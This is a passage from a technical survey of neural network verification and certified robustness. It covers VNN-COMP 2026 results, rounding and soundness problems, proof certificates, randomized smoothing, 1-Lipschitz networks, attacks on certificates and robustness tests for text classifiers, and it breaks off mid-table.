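Ladner and colleagues report on the 2026 competition, which had thirteen tools. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing, and an incorrect result loses 150 points. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than 93.75% of the time. All the tools ran on cloud computers of equal cost.

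The organisers group the instances into benchmarks. The best tool on each benchmark gets a score of 100 and the others get a proportional share. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, so the highest possible score was 2,400. These are the four leading tools, along with a simple baseline:

| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
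| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple (9th) | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

The baseline, SuperSimple, runs a PGD attack, then tries linear bounds, and stops without splitting cases if neither works. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. At least on these benchmarks, a complete verifier therefore helps fairly little with finding failures but a great deal with proving robustness.

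Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, a verifier new in 2026, in two months with Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. The name comes from "vibe coding", in which a person describes what a program should do and an AI model writes the code. Bak described the work in *Verifying neural networks with vibe coding* (July 2026). Vibecheck combines techniques from other verifiers, including zonotopes, mixed-integer programs and optimised slopes, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that its developers think may be new. It decided only 56 fewer instances than α,β-CROWN, which is based on years of published research.

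The scores depend partly on who set the tasks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, and Bak, one of the competition's organisers, proposed or co-proposed three. Developers could also tune their tools to each benchmark, a practice the organisers want to reduce. The ranking might be different on a new network with default settings.

Every benchmark has the same weight, whether it contains 12 instances or 1,080. A lower-ranked tool may decide cases that the winner cannot. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* found that the best verifiers complement each other more than any one dominates. In the 2022 competition, for example, nnenum and PeregriNN performed similarly on fully connected networks, but each solved many instances that the other did not. If one verifier times out on an important property, another is worth trying.

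### The size of the networks and of the questions

The competition's networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but size alone says little about difficulty. These are some of the results for α,β-CROWN:

| Networks | Parameters | Question | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | safety properties over ranges of encounters | 186 of 186 |
| Indoor object recognition | 0.5–7.4 million | camera movements of around 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees | 99 of 100 |
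| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | small changes to every pixel | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image | 18 of 18 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | changes of 1/255 to every pixel | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | changes of 1 to 15 steps to every pixel | 36 of 45 |

VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, is by far the largest network in the table. The tools proved all 18 of its properties, but some of these let only a single pixel change, which leaves most of the network's ReLUs with a fixed sign. Proofs of those properties don't cover changes to the whole image. The properties for the indoor networks are similarly limited because they only cover camera movements within a hundredth of a millimetre, and real cameras move more than that.

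The vision transformers are tiny, with two or three layers and a clean accuracy of about 60%, whereas a standard vision transformer has 12 layers and about 86 million parameters. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 instances undecided, because a transformer multiplies and divides values that all depend on the input, and these steps are hard to bound. For the traffic-sign networks, whose internal values are mostly +1 or −1, the tools found counterexamples in all 36 instances they decided and proved no properties.

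These percentages are not verified accuracies, because the benchmark's designers dropped the transformer instances that a simple bound could prove and those where an attack succeeded, leaving only difficult ones. Another benchmark uses the certified networks on which α,β-CROWN had timed out for 5% of test images. Its designer deliberately included many slow cases, and α,β-CROWN decided 38 of the 60 instances.

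Difficulty can also depend on how a network is written down. A benchmark called Relusplitter takes an existing network and produces another that computes the same function but has more unstable ReLUs. In the example network at ε = 0.45, A is always equal to x1 + x2. One could replace it with

1.5 + ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5) − ReLU(1.5 − x1 − x2)

Relusplitter replaces part of a network with an expression that has the same value at every input in the perturbation set but contains two unstable ReLUs. The network is exactly as robust as before, but harder to verify. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 120 Relusplitter instances, while PyRAT decided 94. A timeout is therefore weak evidence that a network is fragile.

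### Incorrect results and known answers

Verifiers have bugs, so their proofs can be wrong. Eight of the thirteen tools returned at least one incorrect result in the regular track. Agate returned 955, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14 and ACT 10, and three others returned one or two each. These totals include missing or invalid counterexamples, which are much less dangerous than false proofs. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that wrote them out.

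The competition also misses a false proof unless another tool finds a counterexample. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample must supply it, and the organisers check it by running the network on that input. The tool SobolBox, for example, samples many inputs and reports a proof if none of them comes close to violating the property. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound", yet the competition counted 204 of them as correct, including 115 for ACAS Xu.

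The vision transformer result deserves particular caution. ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. Nobody has shown any of these proofs to be false, but the benchmark's designers had already removed the instances where a strong attack succeeded, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also returned incorrect results on two other benchmarks.

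Benchmarks with known answers are a better test. One such benchmark, SAT ReLU, encodes 100 random logic formulas, half of them solvable, as networks. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright decided all 100 correctly, while SuperSimple made 14 errors.

SoundnessBench uses networks with hidden counterexamples that attacks like PGD struggle to find. Of its 60 instances, α,β-CROWN proved 14, found counterexamples to 45 and got one wrong. SuperSimple's PGD attack found no counterexamples. NeuralSAT returned eight incorrect results on SoundnessBench, and most of its other incorrect results came from a benchmark of text classifiers. Passing such tests is good evidence that a verifier is sound, although a bug might still appear only on larger networks or on operations that these benchmarks do not use.

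### Rounding errors

Most verifiers treat a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but computers round. The difference matters most close to a decision boundary. At ε = 0.5, the example network's lowest margin is exactly 0, so the label never flips. If the organisers accepted counterexamples that exceed the limit by 0.0001, a tool could submit x2 = −0.0001, where the margin is −0.0002. The same property could then have both a valid proof and an accepted counterexample from different tools.

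This could happen under the rules before 2026. The organisers now require the input to satisfy the limits exactly, and they calculate the output with one fixed version of a standard program. If the output misses the condition for a counterexample by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its result cannot be used to penalise a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise, because the standard program also rounds and another program might give a slightly different output.

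Rounding can also make a proof about a network wrong for the program that runs it. Suppose a developer adds 100,000,000 to both sums in the example network and subtracts it again in the next layer. In real arithmetic, this doesn't change the scores. But numbers of that size in the common 32-bit format are 8 apart, so the computer loses the original sums. At (1, 0.5), both scores come out as 0 instead of 1.5 and 0.5. The program's margin there is 0, even though the proof correctly shows that the mathematical function has a positive margin.

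Real networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, but an attacker can look for inputs where small errors are enough. Jia and Rinard did this in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), finding altered images that a network misclassified even though a complete verifier had declared it robust around the originals. A simple precaution is to require a proved margin clearly above zero, such as 0.1 rather than 0.0000001, which leaves ample room for ordinary rounding errors.

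Some tools deal with rounding directly. PyRAT's developers say that its results account for rounding when it runs on a CPU, but they do not guarantee this on a GPU. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) argue in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that safety-critical systems need a proof about the software itself. General software verification tools can account for rounding and other details of the code that a mathematical model of the network leaves out.

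### Proof certificates

A counterexample is easy to check, but a proof is harder because it may involve thousands of cases. A proof certificate records enough of the verifier's reasoning for a much simpler program to check the proof. For branch and bound, the certificate contains the tree of splits and a short argument for each final case.

The proof for the example network at ε = 0.45 has two final cases, both of which start from the assumption that B > A. Where x1 − x2 is positive, B − A equals −2 × x2, so −2 × x2 > 0. Adding twice the constraint x2 ≥ 0.05 gives 0 > 0.1, which is false. Where x1 − x2 is negative, B is 0, so −x1 − x2 > 0. Adding x1 ≥ 0.55 and x2 ≥ 0.05 gives 0 > 0.6, which is also false. By the Farkas lemma, whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution, some combination of them gives a contradiction like these.

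The checker only has to multiply, add, and confirm that the cases cover every possibility, regardless of how the verifier found these combinations. It can use exact fractions, which removes rounding errors from the proof, though not from the network when it runs. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote an independent checker for the certificates that Marabou produces.

Certificates would be especially valuable for a tool like Vibecheck, because checking them gives the same assurance whether a person or an AI model wrote the verifier. VNN-COMP does not require certificates yet, but the organisers have made requiring them a long-term goal.

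## Guarantees from random noise and from limits on sensitivity

A verifier tries to prove that a finished network is robust, which gets harder as the network grows. Developers can instead build the classifier so that a guarantee follows from its design. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote of the classifier's predictions, while Lipschitz networks limit how fast the scores can change as the input changes. Both methods have produced guarantees against small changes to ImageNet photographs.

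### Voting over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f, which they call the base classifier, and build a new one from it. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give when someone adds Gaussian noise to the input:

g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + noise) = c)

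The noise has standard deviation σ and is independent for each input value. Earlier researchers had proved weaker guarantees for the same construction, and Cohen and colleagues found the best possible one. Let p_A be the probability of the most likely class under noise, and p_B that of the runner-up. The label of g then stays the same under every change with an ℓ2 distance below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

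Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which converts a share of the area under a bell curve into a number of standard deviations. The theorem holds for any f, including a network of any size or design.

Testers usually estimate only a lower limit on p_A and assume that all the other votes go to one rival. The formula then becomes R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25 and a lower limit of 0.9, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. When there are many classes, this shortcut can give a much smaller radius than the full formula. With the same σ, if p_A is 0.6 and no other class exceeds 0.1, the full formula gives a radius of 0.19 and the short one gives 0.06.

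### Why the vote is stable

The proof looks for the worst base classifier that fits the known vote shares. Suppose there are two classes and f gives the label A to 90% of the noisy copies of x. If an attacker shifts x, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. The old and new clouds overlap, so f must still label many of the copies A. The attacker gains most if f's B region is the 10% of the old cloud that lies farthest in the direction of the shift. The worst base classifier is therefore linear, with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. After a shift of length d, the share of votes for A is still at least

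Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)

With σ = 0.25, a shift of 0.2 can lower the share from 90% to 68%, and a shift of 0.32 can lower it to 50%, where the vote is tied. Since f might be that linear classifier, nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

The example network has a flat boundary of this kind near (1, 0.5). With σ = 0.25, the boundary is two standard deviations away, so class A gets 97.7% of the votes. The certified radius is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which equals the true radius.

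### The procedure and its confidence level

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the input and pick the most common label.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often that label appears.
3. Calculate a lower limit on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above 0.5, return the label and the radius σ × Φ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise, abstain.

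The second step needs new copies because a label chosen for being common in one sample tends to be overrepresented in that sample. For the example network, the procedure typically returns a radius of about 0.49 instead of 0.5.

Each run has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large, so a test set of 10,000 images could produce up to ten false certificates on average. A sound verifier produces false certificates only through bugs or rounding errors.

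Sampling also limits how large the radius can be. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit on p_A is 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, and the radius is about 3.8σ. Ten times as many copies would raise this maximum only to about 4.35σ. To get a much larger radius, the developer has to increase σ, which makes the images harder to classify.

### A guarantee for a different classifier

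The certificate applies to g and not to f, so certifying g and then deploying f to save time gives no guarantee. Suppose we change the example network to output B inside a disc of radius 0.001, about 0.01 away from (1, 0.5). An attacker can then fool the network with a change of about 0.01. But with σ = 0.25, noise lands in the disc only about eight times in a million draws, so the vote hardly changes and the smoothed classifier keeps a certified radius of almost 0.5.

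Using g requires running the network many times for every input. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one image with 100,000 copies. Predicting a label without a radius took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close to call. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

The certificate rules out only a wrong label, so an attacker can still make the system abstain. Some altered inputs within the certified radius may leave the vote nearly tied, and a system that samples only a few noisy copies will then refuse to answer.

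### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Certified accuracy is verified accuracy at a stated radius, except that smoothing's certificates hold only with high probability. Cohen and colleagues measured it on 500 ImageNet photographs, with pixel values from 0 to 1. These are some of their results:

| ℓ2 radius | σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
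| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

More noise allows larger radii but lowers clean accuracy. The base classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images. Training only on clean images would not have been enough, since photographs with this much noise look very different from clean ones.

A radius of 1.0 covers a change of the full 255 steps to one pixel value, or of 8 steps to each of 1,000 values, but only a very small change to every value at once. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that an ℓ2 radius of r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only r/√d for an input with d values. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0026, or about 0.66/255, which is less than one brightness step per value. Matching the ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 that RobustBench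 uses for ImageNet would take an ℓ2 radius of about 6.1, twice the largest in the table.

Higher resolution partly makes up for this. Cohen and colleagues point out that a larger version of the same picture remains recognisable under more noise per pixel, so the developer can choose a larger σ. Converting the guaranteed radius to ℓ∞ still divides it by √d.

### Removing the noise first

A base classifier has to recognise very noisy images, and most networks can't. Denoised smoothing solves this by placing a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of an ordinary classifier. Delattre and Cao (2025) explain in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* that the guarantee still holds because the theorem applies to any base classifier, so the denoiser and the classifier can together count as f. Mistakes by the denoiser lower p_A and shrink the radius, but they do not make the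 certificate false.

The best denoisers for this purpose are diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Developers can combine a public diffusion model with a public classifier without retraining either. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) describes a typical ImageNet system, whose classifier alone has 88.6% accuracy on unperturbed images. Running the denoiser for more steps doesn't always help, since extra steps can add random variation.

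*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) credits this approach with state-of-the-art certificates from off-the-shelf parts. However, according to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), the diffusion model misestimates the noise, so its cleaned images differ systematically from the photographs the classifier trained on. The paper reports that training the classifier to cope with this difference gave the best ℓ2 certificates yet on ImageNet. The approach still requires a lot of computation. Delattre and Cao put the number of samples at 10,000 to 100,000 per input, and every sample now has to pass through two large networks.

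### Dividing the margin by a proven slope

Lipschitz certificates need no sampling. They divide the margin by a proven upper limit on L, the most the margin can change per unit of change in the input. CLEVER does the same division with only an estimate of L, which is not enough for a certificate.

For the example network, the true L under ℓ∞ is 2, which gives the exact radius of 0.5 at (1, 0.5). For a large network, finding the true L is NP-hard. The usual substitute is to find a limit for each layer and multiply them:

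L ≤ L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K

In the example network, raising both inputs by 1 raises x1 + x2 by 2, so the limit for the first layer is 2. ReLU never increases a difference, so its limit is 1. Subtracting score B from score A can double a change again. The product of these limits is 4, which gives a certified radius of only 0.25. The interval bound also gives 0.25, and both radii are too small because the methods ignore that the two scores depend on the same inputs.

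Under ℓ2 the product is exact. The first layer stretches every change by a factor of √2 and the subtraction stretches it by at most √2, so the product is 2 and the radius is again 0.5.

Deep networks rarely have such low sensitivity limits. If each of 110 layers has a limit of 1.2, the product, which is the limit for the whole network, is about 500 million, and the certified radius is practically zero. Szegedy and colleagues found very large limits of this kind in 2013, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026).

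### Networks with a limit of 1

Developers avoid this growth by building every layer so that its limit is 1, because a product of ones is still 1. For an ℓ2 limit, such a 1-Lipschitz network has the certificate

R = margin/√2

The √2 is there because one score can fall while another rises. Calculating R takes only one run of the network, and the result is certain.

Most of these networks use orthogonal layers, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length. An ordinary training step would break this property, and Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep it. The simplest adds a penalty to the training loss:

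penalty = (β/2) × ‖WᵀW − I‖²

Here W is the table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, I is the table that leaves its input unchanged, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero only if W is orthogonal. In practice, training brings the penalty close to zero but not all the way, so the limit is not strictly guaranteed.

A second way is to train an unrestricted matrix θ and calculate the weights from it with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, such as W = exp(θ − θᵀ). For a layer with two inputs, this formula gives a rotation, and training adjusts only the angle. The third way is to change the training algorithm so that every step moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

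A limit of 1 does not by itself make a network robust. A network that gives nearly equal scores to every class has tiny margins and useless certificates. Training therefore has to enlarge the margins, for example with this loss:

loss = max(0, √2 × ε − margin)

In this loss, the margin compares the score of the correct class with the highest score among the other classes, and the loss reaches zero once the certificate covers ε. Multiplying the network's scores by 1,000 defeats many attacks and sampled measures, but it doesn't lower this loss, because the margin and L both grow by a factor of 1,000 and their ratio stays the same.

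The restriction rules out standard transformers. Their attention layers multiply values that depend on the input, so no single limit on their sensitivity holds for every input. Researchers have built versions of attention that have such a limit, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks.

### Current results for 1-Lipschitz networks

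In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained 1-Lipschitz networks with up to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier ones had at most 32 million. They update the orthogonal matrices directly and replace convolutions with an operation that shifts parts of the image by one position. Shifting values doesn't change their size, so the Lipschitz bound of 1 still holds. Instead of ReLU, they take the absolute value of some of the numbers.

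These are some of their results on CIFAR-10, along with older networks for comparison. The radii are ℓ2 distances, so 36/255 is a total change of only 0.14:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley Large (2021) | 74.6% | 61.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL Large (2022) | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| BRONet (2025) | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
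| LipNeXt, 512 million, extra synthetic images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

Much of the gain in the last row comes from the synthetic training images. With similar images, BRONet reaches 78.3% at 36/255. AOL shows that a network can have lower clean accuracy but larger radii, so comparing networks at a single radius is misleading.

On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt network has a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for a radius of 1.0. Its clean accuracy is 41.0% and its certified accuracy at that radius is 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for the best earlier Lipschitz result in their comparison. Larger networks did better, but doubling the parameters from one to two billion added only 1.3 points at radius 1.0.

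Smoothing still certifies far more images at this radius. Cohen and colleagues certified 37% in 2019 with a ResNet-50, a far smaller network than LipNeXt. LipNeXt's advantage is that it needs one run per certificate instead of 100,000.

### HyCAS and the best ImageNet certificates

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents HyCAS, a system that combines noise with Lipschitz limits. Each block has three parallel streams. One removes fine detail from the image, one applies convolutions with a Lipschitz limit of 1, and one applies random filters. All three multiply their values by random numbers between 0 and 1 and add the results to the original values, which can at most double a change. Many blocks together could multiply a change far more than twofold, so the developers rescale the last layer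 to bring the limit for the whole network down to 2.

HyCAS calculates two radii for each input. One comes from the vote under input noise, as in ordinary smoothing. The other is the margin divided by 4, computed from scores averaged over the network's internal randomness. HyCAS returns the larger radius and its label.

This last step is questionable because each radius is valid only for its own classifier, and neither covers a system that switches between the two. At a slightly altered input, the other radius might be larger, and the system could return a different label. A user who wants a guarantee should choose one classifier in advance and report only its radius.

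At a radius of 0.5, Dhar and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 55.6% on ImageNet. At 1.0, the three systems compare as follows:

| Source | Clean accuracy | Certified at radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 57% | 37% |
| Hu and colleagues | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Dhar and colleagues | 69.2% | 41.1% |

HyCAS's lead over plain smoothing is much smaller here than in its own paper. For plain smoothing with σ = 0.25, Dhar and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 48.7% at a radius of 0.25 and zero at 0.5, but Cohen and colleagues reported 49% at 0.5. With σ = 0.5, Dhar and colleagues list 36.8% at a radius of 0.5, but Cohen and colleagues reported 37% at 1.0. Dhar and colleagues seem to list these results at half their true radius. The remaining lead at 1.0 is about four points, and both figures come from about 500 images, so chance could explain much of it.

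The paper's ImageNet comparison also leaves out diffusion-denoised smoothing, so the 55.6% doesn't establish a record. The strongest ImageNet certificates probably still come from systems with diffusion denoisers. HyCAS also raises the time for one run of a ResNet-50 from 4.6 to 68.3 milliseconds, so a vote with 100,000 copies would take almost two hours if the computer processed them one at a time.

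Dhar and colleagues also report high accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, such as 86.9% on chest X-rays with perturbations of up to 8/255. They describe holding the network's random choices fixed while the attack runs. Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 that an attack on a random defence should average over many draws, so an attack that did this might lower the accuracy considerably.

### What a certificate says about an altered input

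Cullen and colleagues object that a certificate doesn't show whether an input is clean or altered, because it proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Their example is a classifier that gives the same class 75% of the votes on every input. With σ = 0.25, smoothing would certify every input at a radius of 0.17.

The example network has the same problem. If an attacker moves the input from (1, 0.5) to (1, −0.5), the scores swap and class B wins by a margin of 1. The certified radius is 0.5, the same as for the original input, so the attack can't be detected from the certificate.

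*Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, 2026) showed that this also happens with realistic images. Its attack, GhostCert, alters ImageNet photographs so that a smoothed classifier gives them a wrong label with a large certified radius. In two examples, the original photographs had radii of 0.40 and 0.58, while the altered ones had 1.23. The attack also worked against a system with a diffusion denoiser, although that system was the hardest to fool.

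None of these certificates was false, as Vo and colleagues stress. The changes in the two examples had ℓ2 sizes of 4 and 6, far larger than the certified radii of the original photographs. Brau and colleagues state that certification is meant to prove only stability, and add that proving correctness would require the system to know the right answer already. Certified accuracy on a test set does take correctness into account, because the tester has the correct labels.

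A stronger reply concerns inputs in use. Distance is symmetric, so if an attacker can change an input by at most ε, the original lies within ε of the input the system receives. A certificate of at least ε for the received input then proves that the classifier would have given the original the same label. That label may still be wrong, but the attack did not cause the error. In the example, an attacker who can move an input by at most 0.4 could not have reached (1, −0.5) from any input labeled A.

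Cullen and colleagues accept that the label stays constant if the attacker is limited in this way, so the dispute is mostly about whether real attackers are limited like this. A change of size 4, spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, shifts each value by less than three brightness steps, which few people would notice. At useful accuracies, current certificates cover only smaller changes. They also don't cover changes such as rotation, which can move an image far in ℓ2 distance without changing its meaning.

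Cullen and colleagues worry that users will hear "guaranteed" and drop other protections. They also warn that published certificates help attackers, who can skip the region where no adversarial example exists, and they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. They concede that a partial guarantee can still improve security. How much it improves depends on the reason for believing that attackers will stay within the certified radius, which has to come from outside the certificate.

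## Text classifiers and language models

The certificates for images depend on a distance between inputs. If no pixel value changes by more than a small ε, the picture almost certainly still shows the same thing. Text has no equally useful distance, because letters can't change by small amounts and the number of changed words is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Adding "not" to "the food is good" reverses its meaning, and a faithful paraphrase may share no words with the original.

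Researchers define the perturbation set by listing the changes they allow, such as typos, synonyms or added web addresses. They have to judge whether each change preserves the correct label. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let an attacker replace each word with any of up to eight similar ones. Chains of similar words connect 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, including "good" and "bad", so a classifier that treated all similar words alike could not distinguish praise from criticism. Their guarantee therefore covers only replacements of words in the original text, not further replacements of the substituted words.

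### Tests with an expected answer

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing text classifiers one behavior at a time. The tester decides how a specific change to a text should affect the output, makes that change to many texts, and reports the share of cases in which the output doesn't match the expectation. If the change should make no difference, as with a typo, the tester doesn't need to know the correct label.

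They tested three commercial services that rate the sentiment of a text, along with two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, that they had trained on film reviews. The texts were tweets about airlines. These are some of the failure rates:

| Change | Expected result | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters | same | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
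| Add a random web address or user name | same | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% | 11.4% | 7.4% |
| Change a person's name | same | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| Add a phrase such as "You are brilliant" | no less positive | 12.6% | 12.4% | 1.4% | 0.2% | 10.2% |

In the first three tests, a case counts as a failure only if the label changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1, so the share of changed labels may be higher than the failure rate. In the last test, a case counts as a failure if the sentiment score falls by more than 0.1, even if the label stays the same.

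A second task was to decide whether two questions have the same meaning. BERT and RoBERTa were both about 91% accurate on the standard test. A single typo changed BERT's answer in 18.2% of cases and RoBERTa's in 12.0%. Given a question and a simple paraphrase of it, BERT wrongly classified the two as different 69% of the time and RoBERTa 25% of the time.

These results date from 2019 and 2020 and are a poor guide to today's services. CheckList still applies because it needs only a model's outputs. In a session of about five hours, a Microsoft team used it to find many unknown bugs in a service the team had already tested extensively. But Ribeiro and colleagues say CheckList isn't suited to worst-case security problems.

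### The wording of a prompt

A general-purpose language model can classify a message by following a written instruction, or prompt. Testers can vary the message and also the prompt, for example by rephrasing the prompt, changing its layout or listing the classes in a different order.

Average accuracy can hide the effect of these changes. Suppose a model sorts 100 messages under five wordings of the same instruction and gets 90 right each time. If it fails on the same ten messages every time, the wording has no effect on which answers are correct, but if it fails on a different ten each time, it sorts only 50 messages correctly under all five wordings. A useful report therefore gives both the average and the share of messages sorted correctly under every wording.

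*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) finds that random changes to a prompt that preserve its meaning can shift the average output of parts of the model in a consistent direction. The same effect can occur in the example network at (1, 1), where the scores are A = 2 and B = 0. Suppose half of all rewordings raise x2 by 0.4 and the other half lower it by 0.4. Score A still averages 2, but B is 0.4 in the first half and 0 in the second, because ReLU sets negative values to 0. B therefore averages 0.2, and the average margin falls from 2 to 1.8.

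The paper's remedy is to estimate such shifts and subtract them, without retraining or correct labels. In the paper's experiments, this recovered a substantial part of the lost performance and raised the share of examples that the researchers could certify. In the example, subtracting 0.2 from B restores the average margin, but the margin still varies from one wording to the next. The correction also gives little assurance against an attacker who searches for the worst wording.

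### Every combination of synonyms

Jia and colleagues proved robustness to every combination of allowed word replacements. The number of combinations grows very quickly with the length of the text. Ten words with five options each give almost ten million versions, and the median film review in their data has 10³¹.

Their method uses interval bounds. A text model represents each word as a list of numbers called a word vector. For each word in the review, the verifier finds the smallest box that contains the vectors of all its allowed replacements, then passes these boxes through the network.

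Suppose the example network classifies a one-word message, and the word and its two synonyms have the vectors (1, 0.5), (1.4, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.6). The box containing them runs from 0.7 to 1.4 in x1 and from 0.3 to 0.6 in x2. Within it, score A is at least 1.0 and score B is at most 1.1, so the lower bound on the margin is −0.1, which is too low to prove that the label stays the same. The lowest actual margin among the three words is 0.6.

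Jia and colleagues reduced this error by training the network on the bounds. They also trained an extra layer that rearranges the word vectors so that synonyms fit into tighter boxes. Without that layer, certified accuracy on reviews set aside for tuning never exceeded 52.2%. These are the results for a convolutional network on 1,000 test reviews:

| Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
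|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With random replacements | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true worst-case accuracy of the last network is between 74.2% and 75.0%, an unusually narrow range. Certifying all 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the attack took more than three hours. The tradeoff was a fall in clean accuracy from 89% to 81%.

*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) instead limits the number of changes. A box around every possible replacement would include texts in which all the words change at once, even if the attacker may change only three. The paper's method takes every version of the text with a single change and multiplies each change by the number allowed. For example, if two changes are allowed and a and b are single changes to a text x, the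 version with both is x + a + b. This is halfway between x + 2a and x + 2b, so it lies in the region between the multiplied versions.

Because text is discrete, a tester can sometimes find the exact worst case by trying everything. Huang and colleagues did this for sentences from film reviews with up to three typos, where each typo replaces a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. The longest list for one sentence had 1,436,026 versions:

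| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy over all versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| With interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The adversarially trained network looked slightly better than the one trained with bounds until the full search lowered its accuracy by 49 points. For synonyms, where there are far fewer versions to search, the full search lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by only 2.2 points. All these networks were shallow, and Huang and colleagues expected the bounds to be looser in deeper ones.

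### Boxes around paraphrases

Word replacement leaves out most of the ways in which people rephrase a sentence. Another approach collects paraphrases and proves a property for the region around them. The safeNLP benchmark in the verification competition works like this, as Ladner and colleagues describe:

1. Take a sentence and produce variants with typos, changed words and complete rewrites by a language model.
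2. Convert each variant into an embedding, a list of 30 numbers meant to represent its meaning.
3. Find the smallest box that contains all these embeddings.
4. Prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the correct label.

One of the two classifiers recognises questions about whether the speaker is a robot, and the other recognises medical questions. Classifiers like these could screen messages before they reach a larger system. Each of the two has 128 hidden units and two outputs. The benchmark contains 1,080 boxes, each with a 20-second limit.

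The proof covers only step 4. It doesn't show that the embedding model places sentences with the same meaning close together, or that a box contains the sentences users will write. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this the embedding gap. They measured it by generating 144,500 variants of the robot questions and 11,209 of the medical ones, then counting how many fell inside the boxes. The verifier in this table is ERAN, which uses over-approximation, and the networks had ordinary training:

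| Questions | Boxes | Boxes proved | Variants inside a box |
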